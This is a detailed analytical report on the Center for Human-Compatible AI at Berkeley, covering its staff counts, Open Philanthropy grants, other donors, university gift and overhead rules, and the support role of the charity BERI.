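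The headcount in the April 2022 report is unreliable. On the first pages of *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) repeated the 2020 figures word for word: 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. He also kept the sentence introducing an account of the center's "first four years", which had ended in 2020. Later in the report he named eight new affiliates, so 18 could be right for both dates only if eight others had left, and he did not mention any such departures. The report has other errors, such as dating one researcher's hiring to August 2022, four months after the report's own date.

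The numbers of new people are more informative, but they cannot simply be added to the 2020 totals, partly because people also left. Russell counted six students who finished doctorates and took jobs elsewhere in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc. Two research engineers, an operations assistant and Jeanmaire also left in that period. Four more students completed their doctorates in the year to April 2023.

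The periods also overlap. A record six doctoral students joined in the fall of 2020 to work with Russell and Dragan. They are probably in both the September 2020 total and the eight who joined between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, so adding 8 to 25 would count them twice. The affiliate figures have a similar problem, since Russell listed Christian as a new affiliate in 2022 but had written in 2020 that Christian had been affiliated with CHAI since early 2017.

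The 2026 column may include people who have left, because CHAI is slow to take them off its page. Of the 20 doctoral students listed with a starting year, seven started in 2019 or 2020, and some of them have probably finished. One of the listed interns was going to work with Toyer, who left for OpenAI in 2024. The column may also be missing newcomers, since the page lists only one student who started in 2025 and none who started in 2026.

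CHAI had about 30 students, postdocs and other researchers in 2020. In 2026 it listed 34, a few of whom have probably left, so the number has hardly changed in six years. There are now fewer students and more postdocs and senior researchers. One of the senior researchers, Andrew Critch, works at CHAI part-time and spends most of his time running a company.

Only the number of affiliates clearly grew, from 18 in 2020 to 30. The progress reports list 12 additions, which matches the increase, but this is partly a coincidence. Emmons, for example, became an affiliate after finishing his doctorate, and the reports don't count him as an addition. Staff fell from five to three, though the 2020 figure may have included research engineers, whom CHAI now lists with the researchers.

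### What the other universities contributed

The 2016 plan, as Steele described it, was for a nationwide research effort in which Cornell would first collaborate with Berkeley and Michigan, and experts in economics, philosophy and the social sciences would soon join. Having professors from three universities helped at the launch because Open Philanthropy wanted mainstream AI researchers to accept safety as part of their field, and Selman and Halpern were senior figures with no obvious need to attach themselves to a fringe subject.

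The research that the satellite groups did for CHAI is much harder to find. In 2020 Russell listed the center's output in detail, with 14 entries covering books, papers and a long report on existential risk. He noted at the top that the list did not include work from Michigan and Cornell, which implies that there was some, but he did not describe it. As a result, the fullest account of CHAI's first four years is almost entirely about Berkeley.

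The 2022 report lists two papers from Cornell. Selman's is on training a machine to solve hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, by giving it a planned sequence of tasks. Richardson and Halpern's is on probabilistic dependency graphs, part of Richardson's work on how to represent what an agent knows and values. The report lists no papers by Wellman or Baveja. In the 2023 report, Russell listed no papers from Cornell or Michigan, but he grouped publications under himself, affiliates, research fellows and students, with no heading for co-investigators. Abbeel's papers are missing too, so the gap is weak evidence of how much Cornell and Michigan produced.

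Griffiths made the best-documented contribution from outside Berkeley, and much of it began while he was still there. He and Dragan guided Jaime Fisac, then a Berkeley doctoral student, in work on the cooperative game at the center of CHAI's theory. Earlier solutions assumed the person and the robot were both perfectly rational and had agreed in advance how to coordinate. Fisac and his colleagues instead used models from cognitive science in which the person acts partly to teach and the robot interprets the person's actions as lessons. Their results suggested this made the robot a better collaborator. Griffiths also co-wrote a 2019 paper on whether machines coordinate better with people if they first learn how people behave.

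The economists, philosophers and social scientists did join, mostly as affiliates and mostly from Berkeley. In the spring of 2020 Russell taught a graduate course, Foundations for Beneficial AI, with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Much of it dealt with how to make decisions on behalf of people who want different things. For this part of the plan, Berkeley colleagues in other departments proved more useful than computer scientists at other universities.

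Apart from its satellite groups, CHAI also reached other universities through its annual workshop. Attendance grew from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online. People from more than 100 institutions took part in 2021, and more than 200 people came in 2023. Russell reported that slightly more than half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That figure probably overstates the workshop's effect, because it is self-reported and past participants recommend who should be invited.

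Former students and postdocs have taken CHAI's ideas to other universities. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Fisac at Princeton, Mohan at Oregon State and Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI. He also counted Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford among the center's alumni, though she came from another Berkeley lab and knew CHAI through her work with Dragan. Some of these professors' students now come to CHAI. Julian Yocum did his master's degree under Hadfield-Menell at MIT, interned at CHAI, and started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024.

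The original branches have no comparable number of students on record. Of the 21 graduate students on CHAI's list, 12 name Russell as a supervisor and none names a supervisor at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. Richardson, the one Cornell student whose work with the center is documented, appears only as a former intern. Since Halpern's death, Selman has been CHAI's only investigator at Cornell.

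## The 2021 renewal and the other donors

The founding grant covered the five years to August 2021. Before that period ended, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to the university for CHAI. These three direct grants total $17,710,796, which excludes the money Open Philanthropy sent to BERI for work with the center.

| Award date | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | five years | $1,111,110 |
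| November 2019 | $200,000 | two years | $100,000 |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | five years | $2,391,049 |

### The 2019 supplement

Good Ventures awarded the second grant in November 2019, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Daniel Dewey investigated it for Open Philanthropy, which said CHAI planned to spend the money on research by graduate students and postdocs.

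The supplement raised the yearly value of the direct grants by 9 percent. Open Philanthropy had already recommended two gifts totaling $1,450,016 for four years of safety research at Berkeley under Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Each professor was to spend about 20 percent of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. That is about $90,600 per student per year, including the professors' share. By this rough measure, the supplement would have paid for one more student for two years, with a little left over.

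That month Open Philanthropy also recommended $705,000 over two years to BERI to support CHAI. The direct grant was probably a stopgap for researchers the university itself had to pay. It is weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy already intended to renew the founding grant.

### The renewal

The renewal was worth about $2.39 million a year, 2.15 times the annual rate of the founding grant. It was awarded about seven months before the first five-year period ended. If CHAI had spent the founding grant evenly, it would have had about $650,000 left by then. If it had spent at the rate Russell planned for his first year, it would have run out of money before the renewal unless other donors had covered the difference.

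Neither funder published a start date. The five-year renewal may have run from January 2021 to January 2026, or from August 2021, when the founding period ended, to August 2026.

The size of the renewal is less certain than the table suggests. Open Philanthropy first recorded it as $11,355,246, then changed the figure to $11,955,246 in April 2024 without giving a reason. Good Ventures made the same change in its own record. EA Forum's total of over $17.1 million by June 2022 supports the older figure, which brings the three direct grants to $17,110,796.

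The two figures differ by exactly $600,000, which changes only one digit, from 3 to 9. Either a corrected typing error or an extra payment could explain this. Extra money seems likelier, because a typing error would have had to go uncorrected for three years in a grant of this size, on a page that Berkeley staff had reviewed. The round sum also fits a top-up.

The timing of the extra $600,000 matters a little for the center's budget. Spread over the whole period, it adds $120,000 a year. If CHAI received it in the spring of 2024, the money had to cover at most about two and a half years and would have raised the yearly rate by at least $240,000 toward the end of the renewal. Either way, Open Philanthropy decided in 2021 to double its support, since the original figure alone was 2.04 times the founding rate.

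### What the funder explained in 2016 and in 2021

Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal grant was more than twice as large as its 2016 founding grant, but the public explanation for it was about a tenth as long. In 2016 it explained why the field needed an academic center, why Russell should lead it, how much he could spend, who else might fund it, and how likely it thought the center was to succeed. In 2021 it gave one sentence of reasoning, which was that a multi-year commitment and more money would let CHAI "expand its research and student training" on the risks of advanced AI.

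That sentence describes what the money was for, but not what CHAI had achieved with the first $5.5 million, why the funding should double, or how much other donors were giving. Open Philanthropy also did not report whether its 2016 forecast about the center's spending and reputation had come true, although the renewal was a natural time to do so.

Open Philanthropy wrote little about the renewal, but it described the 2019 supplement and later awards to other Berkeley researchers just as briefly, so the short write-up is not a sign of doubt about CHAI. A renewal also needs less explanation than a first grant, because the original reasons still apply. But outsiders can examine the decision to start the center much more closely than the decision to double its funding.

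Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, gave donors the closest thing to a published assessment of CHAI by Open Philanthropy's staff. It deferred to Dewey on technical AI safety and reported his view that there was "some evidence" that CHAI was helping the field to grow. His view came from a list of suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy's staff had written in 2017, when the center was about a year old. By 2021 there was much more evidence, such as the careers of CHAI's first graduates, but Open Philanthropy did not publish an updated view.

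Russell had made his own case a few months earlier in the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), dated September 30, which listed six areas for future work. Three were theoretical: the basic theory of assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to learn; embedded agency, which concerns machines that are part of the world they reason about; and cooperation among several AI systems. The other three were making the theory practical, drawing on the social sciences, and a mixture of training, policy and public leadership. He expected the risks from interactions among many independent AI systems to become a significant part of CHAI's agenda.

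Open Philanthropy's "research and student training" could cover nearly all of this. It probably saw the progress report or something similar before deciding, but it did not publish which plans it was funding or any targets for the number of students or papers. CHAI could therefore change direction without contradicting Open Philanthropy's public statements, although a private agreement may have been more specific.

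### What has replaced the renewal

No successor to the renewal is public as of early December 2026. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) lists no new grant for the center among its published awards, and neither CHAI's news nor the press has reported one. CHAI was still asking for money in November. Its *Donate* page asks donors to use an online form or send a check, with the center's name on the memo line, to the UC Berkeley Foundation, which accepts gifts for the university. The page mentions no new sponsor.

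The lack of a newer published grant does not show that the funding has stopped. CHAI may still be spending the renewal, particularly if the university accepted it as a gift, which usually comes with few conditions on when it is spent. Coefficient Giving may have made a grant it has not yet published, or another donor may have taken over privately. CHAI still listed its directors and many researchers in the fall of 2026, so it evidently has some source of income, but the list is too outdated to rule out a shrinking budget.

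In 2025, the last full year of the renewal, Open Philanthropy supported several other projects at Berkeley:

- $775,000 in February for Dragan's laboratory, InterACT, which works on AI agents that cooperate with people, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Open Philanthropy added $59,400 to BERI for the same laboratory.
- $2,587,634 over three years in May, for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. Steinhardt, his students and other people affiliated with Berkeley are to use it for safety research.
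- $100,000 for a summer course on red-teaming, the practice of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Andrew Reddie led it, and Open Philanthropy listed the grant among its awards on AI risk.

These come to about $3.5 million, more than one year's funding under the CHAI renewal. Open Philanthropy had already been supporting both the center and individual professors for years. It paid for Levine and Dragan's project soon after CHAI opened. In December 2019, a month after the $200,000 supplement, it awarded $1,111,000 over three years for research that Steinhardt led, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. He received further support in March 2022, in the second year of CHAI's renewal.

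Open Philanthropy made much the same argument for Levine and Dragan's project as for the center. It hoped the project would encourage top researchers to work on safety and build a pipeline of younger ones. Dragan is one of CHAI's co-investigators, so some of the money for her laboratory probably supported students whom CHAI counts as its own.

By 2025, most of the new money was for computing power instead of salaries, because experiments on large models had become so expensive. The awards to laboratories also now run past the end of CHAI's renewal, with Steinhardt's lasting until about May 2028. If Coefficient Giving does not renew its support for the center, its Berkeley funding will have moved to individual laboratories, but more because its grants to the center ended than because it started a new kind of grant. The laboratory awards are weak evidence of a decision about CHAI, as all of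 them came at least seven months before the renewal could have ended.

### Jaan Tallinn's gifts

CHAI's second-largest donor on record is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given widely to work on existential risk. He gave to the center after a review by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly evaluates applications for donors, who then decide how much to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, money that had also come from Tallinn.

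At Open Philanthropy, one staff member investigates a case. SFF instead combines the judgments of several people. In the second half of 2020 it asked six "recommenders" to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organization. The donors decided how much they trusted each recommender, and a spreadsheet combined these judgments into suggested amounts, which the donors could adjust. SFF designed the process to favor applicants that at least one recommender was excited about over those that everyone found acceptable.

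The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $779,000 from Tallinn to the UC Berkeley Foundation for CHAI's general support, the largest amount on the list. CHAI (2020) announced the gift on December 20, 2020, as $799,000 from SFF, without mentioning Tallinn. The smaller figure is probably right, since EA Forum's total for SFF is also just under $780,000, and the larger one looks like a one-digit error.

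The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a further $898,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2021 for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI, again with the UC Berkeley Foundation as the recipient. This money is harder to classify than the 2020 gift because it was for one CHAI researcher, and CHAI could not spend it on other people. SFF also warned that some of the listed grants might not go ahead for practical reasons. CHAI announced the 2020 gift, but there is no known CHAI announcement confirming this one.

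The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Critch among the recommenders who advised Tallinn and SFF at the end of 2019. He is not a named recommender for either of the rounds in which CHAI or his own work received money, although some recommenders in both rounds were anonymous. Tallinn's support is therefore not a fully independent judgment of the center, though it came through a different process and from a different fortune than Open Philanthropy's.

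If both gifts went ahead, Tallinn gave $1,677,000, about as much as eight months of the renewal.

### Effective Altruism Funds and small donors

Effective Altruism Funds pools donations and lets small committees decide where the money goes. According to EA Forum, it had given CHAI over $120,000 by June 2022. This includes $48,000 that one of the committees, the Long-Term Future Fund, granted for research engineers in the round covered by its report *May 2021* (2021).

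The Long-Term Future Fund also had a personal link to CHAI. The fund's *September 2020* (2020) announced that Adam Gleave, then a CHAI doctoral student, had become one of its managers. The fund wanted managers who knew AI safety well enough to judge applications, and in 2020 a large share of such people worked at the organizations that were applying.

Individual donors have given much less, judging from CHAI's announcements. In *Spring Donations* (2021), the center thanked Founders Pledge for $2,330 and other people for $17,746 given through its online form. The total of $20,076 equaled about three days of funding from the renewal. CHAI wrote that it relied on donations to produce its research, but it relied mainly on the large ones.

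Many small donors were probably following the lead of Open Philanthropy, the main funder. Founders Pledge gave Open Philanthropy's recommendation as the first reason for its own. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, explains in *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* that it used to recommend the center because of Founders Pledge's evaluation. It also counted Open Philanthropy's funding in the center's favor. It has since dropped the recommendation because it now recommends only charities chosen by evaluators it has examined, not because of any new judgment about the center's work. It still accepts donations for CHAI.

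### Government money

The National Science Foundation paid for CHAI's October 2022 workshop through its Convergence Accelerator, a program that brings different disciplines together on practical problems. The participants included AI researchers and specialists in control theory, health care, defense and law. A related online workshop on ethical design took place that autumn.

Russell did not give the amount. Founders Pledge put the cost of CHAI's own annual workshop at about $1,000 per in-person attendee, which suggests about $50,000 for the 51 people at this one. Participants came from as far away as Australia, so it may have cost more, but the funding was not a large source of income. It mattered more as a sign that the agency had begun to take an interest, as Russell had thought it might once there was a technical framework.

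Some government or private money may also have supported CHAI's students without passing through the center. In November 2024, for example, CHAI reported that its doctoral student Rachel Freedman had won a fellowship from the Cooperative AI program, which gives students financial support (*Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). Such fellowships reduce what a center has to spend on a student, but they do not appear in its list of donors.

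### The main funder's share

The gifts from other donors for which an amount is public come to about $1.8 million since the center opened.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, general support | December 2020 | $779,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, for Critch's work | first half of 2021 | $898,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | by June 2022 | over $120,000 |
| Founders Pledge | spring 2021 | $2,330 |
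| Online donors | spring 2021 | $17,746 |
| National Science Foundation, workshop | October 2022 | not published |

Open Philanthropy's three direct grants are therefore about 91 percent of the known total. The result depends somewhat on what one counts:

- Without the gift for Critch, the share rises to 95 percent.
- With the research money that Russell already had when the center opened, it falls to 82 percent. This is a low estimate of the share, because little of that money was free for the center.
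- Money paid to BERI makes almost no difference. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to BERI between July 2017 and February 2022, worth about $2.5 million, mostly for its work with CHAI, but Tallinn and others gave to BERI as well, and the share stays between 90 and 91 percent.
- Adding Open Philanthropy's awards to Dragan, including the project she shared with Levine, raises it by about one point.

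According to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*, Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book, an amount too small to affect any of these figures.

Missing data are a bigger problem than the choice of what to count. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but donors to the UC Berkeley Foundation do not have to disclose their gifts. CHAI's known donation notices cover only December 2020 and the spring of 2021, and CHAI names the research institute CITRIS as a sponsor without giving an amount. These gaps make Open Philanthropy's share look larger than it was.

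If individuals had given CHAI an unreported $20,000 every spring and fall for ten years, Open Philanthropy's share of the total would only fall from 91 to 89 percent. Other donors would have had to give about $4.1 million in unreported gifts, more than twice what they are on record as giving, to bring that share below three-quarters. This is possible over ten years. They would have had to give about $15.9 million in unreported gifts to bring it below half, which is hard to believe because CHAI would then have had a second major funder that neither its progress reports nor its list of sponsors mentions.

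The estimate is most reliable for the years up to mid-2021, when most of the other gifts with known dates arrived. The record since then consists of the renewal, the April 2024 update, a workshop of unknown cost and a few smaller items, so nobody outside the center and its donors can calculate who has paid for it in 2026.

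## University spending rules and the help from BERI

Berkeley holds CHAI's money and can be slow to spend it on everyday support. In 2017 the center arranged its first workshop at short notice and needed people to set up outside business hours, when university staff were not available. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student, was maintaining the website she had built for the center while CHAI tried to hire a contractor through the university. BERI described both problems in a grant proposal that year. CHAI was less than a year into a five-year grant, so neither problem came from a shortage of money.

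Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the page for its first grant to the charity. It therefore paid BERI to hire people and buy things for the center. By 2025 it had recommended $3,535,050 for this, about a fifth of what it gave the university for CHAI.

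### Gifts and sponsored awards

The University of California system, which includes Berkeley, classifies outside money as gifts or sponsored awards. Its current definitions are in *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022). A gift is a voluntary contribution from a funder who has charitable intent, receives no substantial benefit in return and keeps no control over the money. A sponsored award requires the university to provide something to the funder, such as a defined piece of work.

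The university always treats money as a sponsored award if it comes from the federal government, pays for testing the funder's own materials or software, or comes with terms that give the funder rights in the university's inventions or control over how the university releases its results. In other cases, university staff weigh the terms. A precise scope of work, a fixed period, line-item spending reports and a duty to return unspent money all suggest a sponsored award. A gift is usually irrevocable, and the university decides how to spend it within the area the donor chose.

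Donors can restrict a gift to one purpose and ask for general progress reports without turning it into a sponsored award. The donor's name for the money doesn't affect how the university classifies it. According to the university's guidance, private foundations almost always use the word "grant", even for money that the university treats as a gift.

This explains how CHAI and its funder can describe the center's funding differently and both be correct. Open Philanthropy calls its payments grants. Russell wrote in 2022 that the center's "primary support comes in the form of gifts", and a year later he again described CHAI as supported by gifts from independent donors.

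The university has not published how it classed the three direct grants, but most of the evidence suggests they were gifts. The money was private, the purposes were broad, such as expanding research and student training, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have claimed any rights over the results. The main evidence against this is that each grant covered a fixed period of two or five years, though that may only be how long Open Philanthropy expected the money to last. The university received all three grants before it adopted its 2022 policy, while a 1980 version applied. Staff considered similar factors under the older policy, but it did not separate decisive factors from suggestive ones.

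Russell's two statements make his account more likely, because the director of a center would normally know how the university treats its main source of income. If he is right, CHAI probably does not have to return any of the 2021 renewal left after five years. But the money for its October 2022 workshop came from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, so it must have been a sponsored award.

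### Where $100 goes

Berkeley takes a one-time fee of 10.5 percent from research gifts, according to its *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2021). Research gifts support the research of named professors or a research program and require no deliverables, so gifts to CHAI's research should fall under this policy. Of the 10.5 percentage points, 7.5 go to the unit that administers the gift, 2 to the central offices that handle research, and 1 to funds for future research. On most other gifts, Berkeley takes 5 percent to pay for fundraising. The rate for research gifts has probably been the same since at least March 2016, because the policy's list of revisions since then does not mention a change.

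Berkeley adds overhead, also called indirect costs, to sponsored awards as a percentage of a project's direct costs, at a rate it negotiates with the federal government. According to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025), Berkeley's rate for on-campus research was 57 percent when CHAI opened, 59 percent in the year of the 2021 renewal, and 60.5 percent from the following year. *Contracts & Grants*, from Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the same 60.5 percent under an April 2024 agreement, and 40 percent for sponsored work other than research. The rate doesn't apply to some direct costs, such as expensive equipment, so overhead is usually a smaller percentage of total direct costs than the stated rate.

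University of California campuses use federally negotiated rates mainly with federal agencies, according to the university's *Federally-Negotiated Rate Agreements and Federally-Negotiated Rates*. Private funders often set their own limits. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps university overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, so a $110 grant can include at most $10 of overhead. The policy had the same cap when the funder was called Open Philanthropy.

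The table shows where $100 goes under each route. The BERI figures come from the budget of the first grant for CHAI, in which $162,490 of the $403,890 paid for BERI's core operations.

| Route | Taken for administration | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Research gift to Berkeley | $10.50 | $89.50 |
| Other gift to Berkeley | $5.00 | $95.00 |
| Sponsored award from Coefficient Giving | up to $9.09 | at least $90.91 |
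| Federal research award | up to $37.69 | at least $62.31 |
| BERI's first grant for CHAI | $40.23 | $59.77 |

Recording money from CHAI's main funder as a gift rather than a sponsored award makes little difference, at most a few dollars in every $100. In any case, university employees may not mislabel money to avoid overhead or fees. Overhead on federal money is much higher. The National Science Foundation award that Russell sought in 2016 was worth up to $2 million a year. If that maximum included overhead, as is usual, Berkeley's rate could have reduced it to about $1.27 million for research. The founding grant would have left about $994,000 a year after the gift fee, so the gap between the two was smaller than their totals suggested.

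The 10.5 percent fee on the whole gift equals 11.7 percent of what is left, which exceeds the funder's 10 percent cap on overhead. Perhaps the funder does not count a gift fee as overhead, or Berkeley made an exception. If a donor refuses to pay the 5 percent charge, a dean or vice chancellor covers it, but Berkeley's policy describes no such procedure for research gifts.

Open Philanthropy probably sized the founding grant to leave the center $1 million a year after a charge of this kind. The total of $5,555,550 is five payments of $1,111,110, and taking 10 percent off one of those payments leaves $999,999. No public document confirms this explanation, but it is hard to think of another reason for choosing that number.

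BERI's share for administration was the highest of all, though its budget included setting up a new charity that also intended to serve other groups. Its core staff would also have done some of the work that Berkeley's fee covers. Still, the first grant cannot have gone through BERI to save on overhead, and the extra money bought speed and flexibility.

### Why the university is slower

A gift frees CHAI from most of the donor's conditions, but the university's rules still apply. Berkeley controls the money once it accepts it, and anyone CHAI hires with it becomes an employee or contractor of the university. Only authorized officials can accept money, and if its status is unclear, several offices have to agree on how to classify it. Public universities also generally have to advertise jobs, fit them to standard pay scales, and review contracts and purchases before anyone signs. These checks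 guard against favoritism and waste and are reasonable for a permanent post, but they are a lot of work for a three-week website contract.

BERI argued in its proposal that a small nonprofit could try out several contractors on short projects with little paperwork, decide quickly on funding, and pay for almost anything that helped. It thought larger institutions often found this much harder. BERI was asking for money at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but it included supporting statements from Milli and from Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator at Berkeley. Kone wrote that BERI could fill the gaps between the hours her department worked and what CHAI needed. BERI chose these statements, but Kone in particular had little to gain by admitting that the university's staff could not meet CHAI's needs. No one has published figures on how long a typical CHAI hire or purchase takes.

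BERI also pointed out that students build careers on papers and get little credit for releasing usable software or repeating other people's experiments. A contractor who wants a job in industry can point to that work as an achievement. This is a good reason for CHAI to have engineers, but a weaker reason for BERI to employ them, since Berkeley can hire engineers too. CHAI's small grants from other donors in 2021 included money for research engineers.

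The difficulty may not be unique to AI safety. In February 2022 Sawyer Bernath, who runs BERI, posted *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Aaron Gertler suggested asking J-PAL, a network that works with hundreds of development researchers, because it might know what kinds of support they need most. He thought J-PAL gave some support itself, but guessed that much of it did not overlap with BERI's.

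### Andrew Critch's charity

Andrew Critch founded BERI, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and it became a legal entity in February 2017. It is a public charity that offers free services to university groups working to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. At first it supported only people working on AI safety, because that was where its leaders had experience.

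Critch, BERI's founder and executive director, was also a research scientist at CHAI, and Russell listed him as one in 2022. He was therefore one of the researchers the charity existed to help, which bears on the later question of the center's independence. BERI wrote in 2017 that he was a volunteer and a full-time AI safety researcher who wanted to spend at most one day a week managing the charity. Bernath took over from him in 2020.

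BERI was tiny at the start. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it received a grant of $50,000 in the spring of 2017, of which $14,838 came from the Long-Term Future Fund. When it applied to Open Philanthropy, it had a volunteer director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It had about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan due that year.

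By the end of 2017 BERI was also a grantmaker. Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to its grants program that December, and in January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, to help it buy a permanent venue. That money was unrelated to CHAI, so BERI's total income is far too high an estimate of its help to the center.

BERI's sources of income also differ from CHAI's. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $5 million from others. Open Philanthropy was CHAI's dominant donor but supplied only about a fifth of BERI's money, and about three-quarters of its contribution to BERI was for work with CHAI.

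### The 2017 proposal

Before applying for the grant, BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, who helped set up CHAI's first workshop when Berkeley's staff could not. It also lent CHAI a professional web developer, who usually made requested changes to the website the same day. Milli wrote that this left her more time to study AI safety.

These were small favors, and BERI wanted to do much more. It asked for money to hire contractors for CHAI in six roles, here roughly in order of priority:

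| Role | Work for CHAI |
|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | Release CHAI's software publicly, reproduce other groups' results, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and compare them |
| Special projects | Odd jobs, such as finding design firms or comfortable desks |
| Event coordinator | Venues, registration and arrangements on the day |
| Typesetter | Formatting papers |
| Python developer | Review code and fix conflicts between software packages |
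| Illustrator | Graphics for papers and talks |

Some of the engineers were to help CHAI develop AI virtual assistant software. The center hoped this work would teach it how to control more advanced systems. The other jobs are the kind of support work that companies provide for their researchers but doctoral students often do themselves.

BERI planned to try candidates out on a smaller project, typically for about two months, before committing to them. It budgeted for several trials per role because it expected some candidates to fall short. This is the clearest difference from ordinary university hiring, where an employer usually has to judge candidates from applications and interviews.

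The budget covered a year and a half. BERI asked for $162,490 for its core operations, including a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer, and $241,400 for the CHAI contractors. It also offered to expand its work, partly for other researchers, for another $245,810. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890, the sum of the first two amounts. It evidently wanted BERI to prove itself with CHAI before paying for any expansion, although it thought the charity might help other universities later.

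BERI admitted that it did not yet have a robust track record, and that it was hard to forecast results for a service that responds to requests. It said it would record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, how satisfied researchers were and the hours its contractors worked. It would share these records with funders in confidence but not put them on its website. Open Philanthropy may therefore have had good evidence about the first grant when it considered the second, but the public does not have that evidence.

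### The later grants for CHAI

Open Philanthropy recommended four more grants to BERI specifically for CHAI. The 2024 grant first appeared as $500,000, but the table uses the later figure.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers, two years of other support |
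| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time system administrator |
| 2024 | $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns over two years |
| Total | $3,535,050 | |

Open Philanthropy made the January 2019 award, also listed in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, because it believed, after talking to professors and students, that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". The BERI employees were to be "dedicated" to CHAI, which is much closer to a permanent team than the occasional contractors of 2017. Ten months later Open Philanthropy paid for another year of researchers on BERI's payroll, so it was apparently satisfied with the arrangement.

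According to Open Philanthropy, BERI was to use the 2022 grant to set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire someone part-time to help run the cluster. Giving the money to BERI may have saved a small amount, since Berkeley would have taken about $118,000 from a research gift of the same size. Speed was probably more important, because researchers who train models need the machines soon after they decide on an experiment. But universities can handle such purchases, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant for Jacob Steinhardt's computing power went directly to Berkeley, so the funder did not consider an outside charity essential.

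Open Philanthropy first described the internship grant as $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* has a later version of the text, which gives $1,050,000 over the same period and notes that the amount changed in May 2025. Unlike the correction to the 2021 renewal, this change is too large to be a typing error, so the funder presumably added $550,000.

BERI is well suited to supporting interns. Most stay for a short time, and many come from other universities, so putting each one on Berkeley's payroll would mean a lot of paperwork for a few months' work. Ram Rachum (2025), an intern, wrote in *Research update* on June 1, shortly after the funder updated the grant amount, that he was working alongside 20 other interns. If the grant covered 21 interns a year, it provided about $25,000 for each, including software and computing. That is a plausible cost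 for a few months in Berkeley, but Rachum did not say who paid him, and other donors may have supported some of the group.

Other grants to BERI helped CHAI only indirectly, so the total excludes them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $100,000 for general support, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists CHAI among the groups BERI served. A later $70,000 grant let BERI take on more university groups in 2024. Open Philanthropy also used BERI to support laboratories led by people from CHAI. Besides Anca Dragan's laboratory, it supported the Algorithmic Alignment Group, led by former CHAI student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with $30,000 over three years.

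### What BERI delivered

Public evidence about BERI's work for CHAI is thin, and the best of it concerns engineers. Russell reported that two research engineers, Steven Wang and Cody Wild, left in the 18 months to the end of 2021, Wang for a master's degree in Zurich and Wild for Google Research. Both co-authored CHAI papers. Wild worked on a study, which *MIT Technology Review* covered, of how one AI player can defeat another by behaving in ways its opponent has not learned to handle. Wang co-wrote *imitation* with nine others. It is a set of clean, reusable programs for machines that learn by copying demonstrations, and Russell listed it among the center's output for the following year.

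The *imitation* software is almost exactly what BERI had planned for its machine learning engineer, and Wild's move to Google fits BERI's idea that the job would suit people heading for industry. The dates also match the 2019 grants. But Russell did not say whether Berkeley or BERI employed the two engineers, and CHAI could have paid them from other money. Even less information is available about the virtual assistant software and the computing cluster, whose size and completion date are not public.

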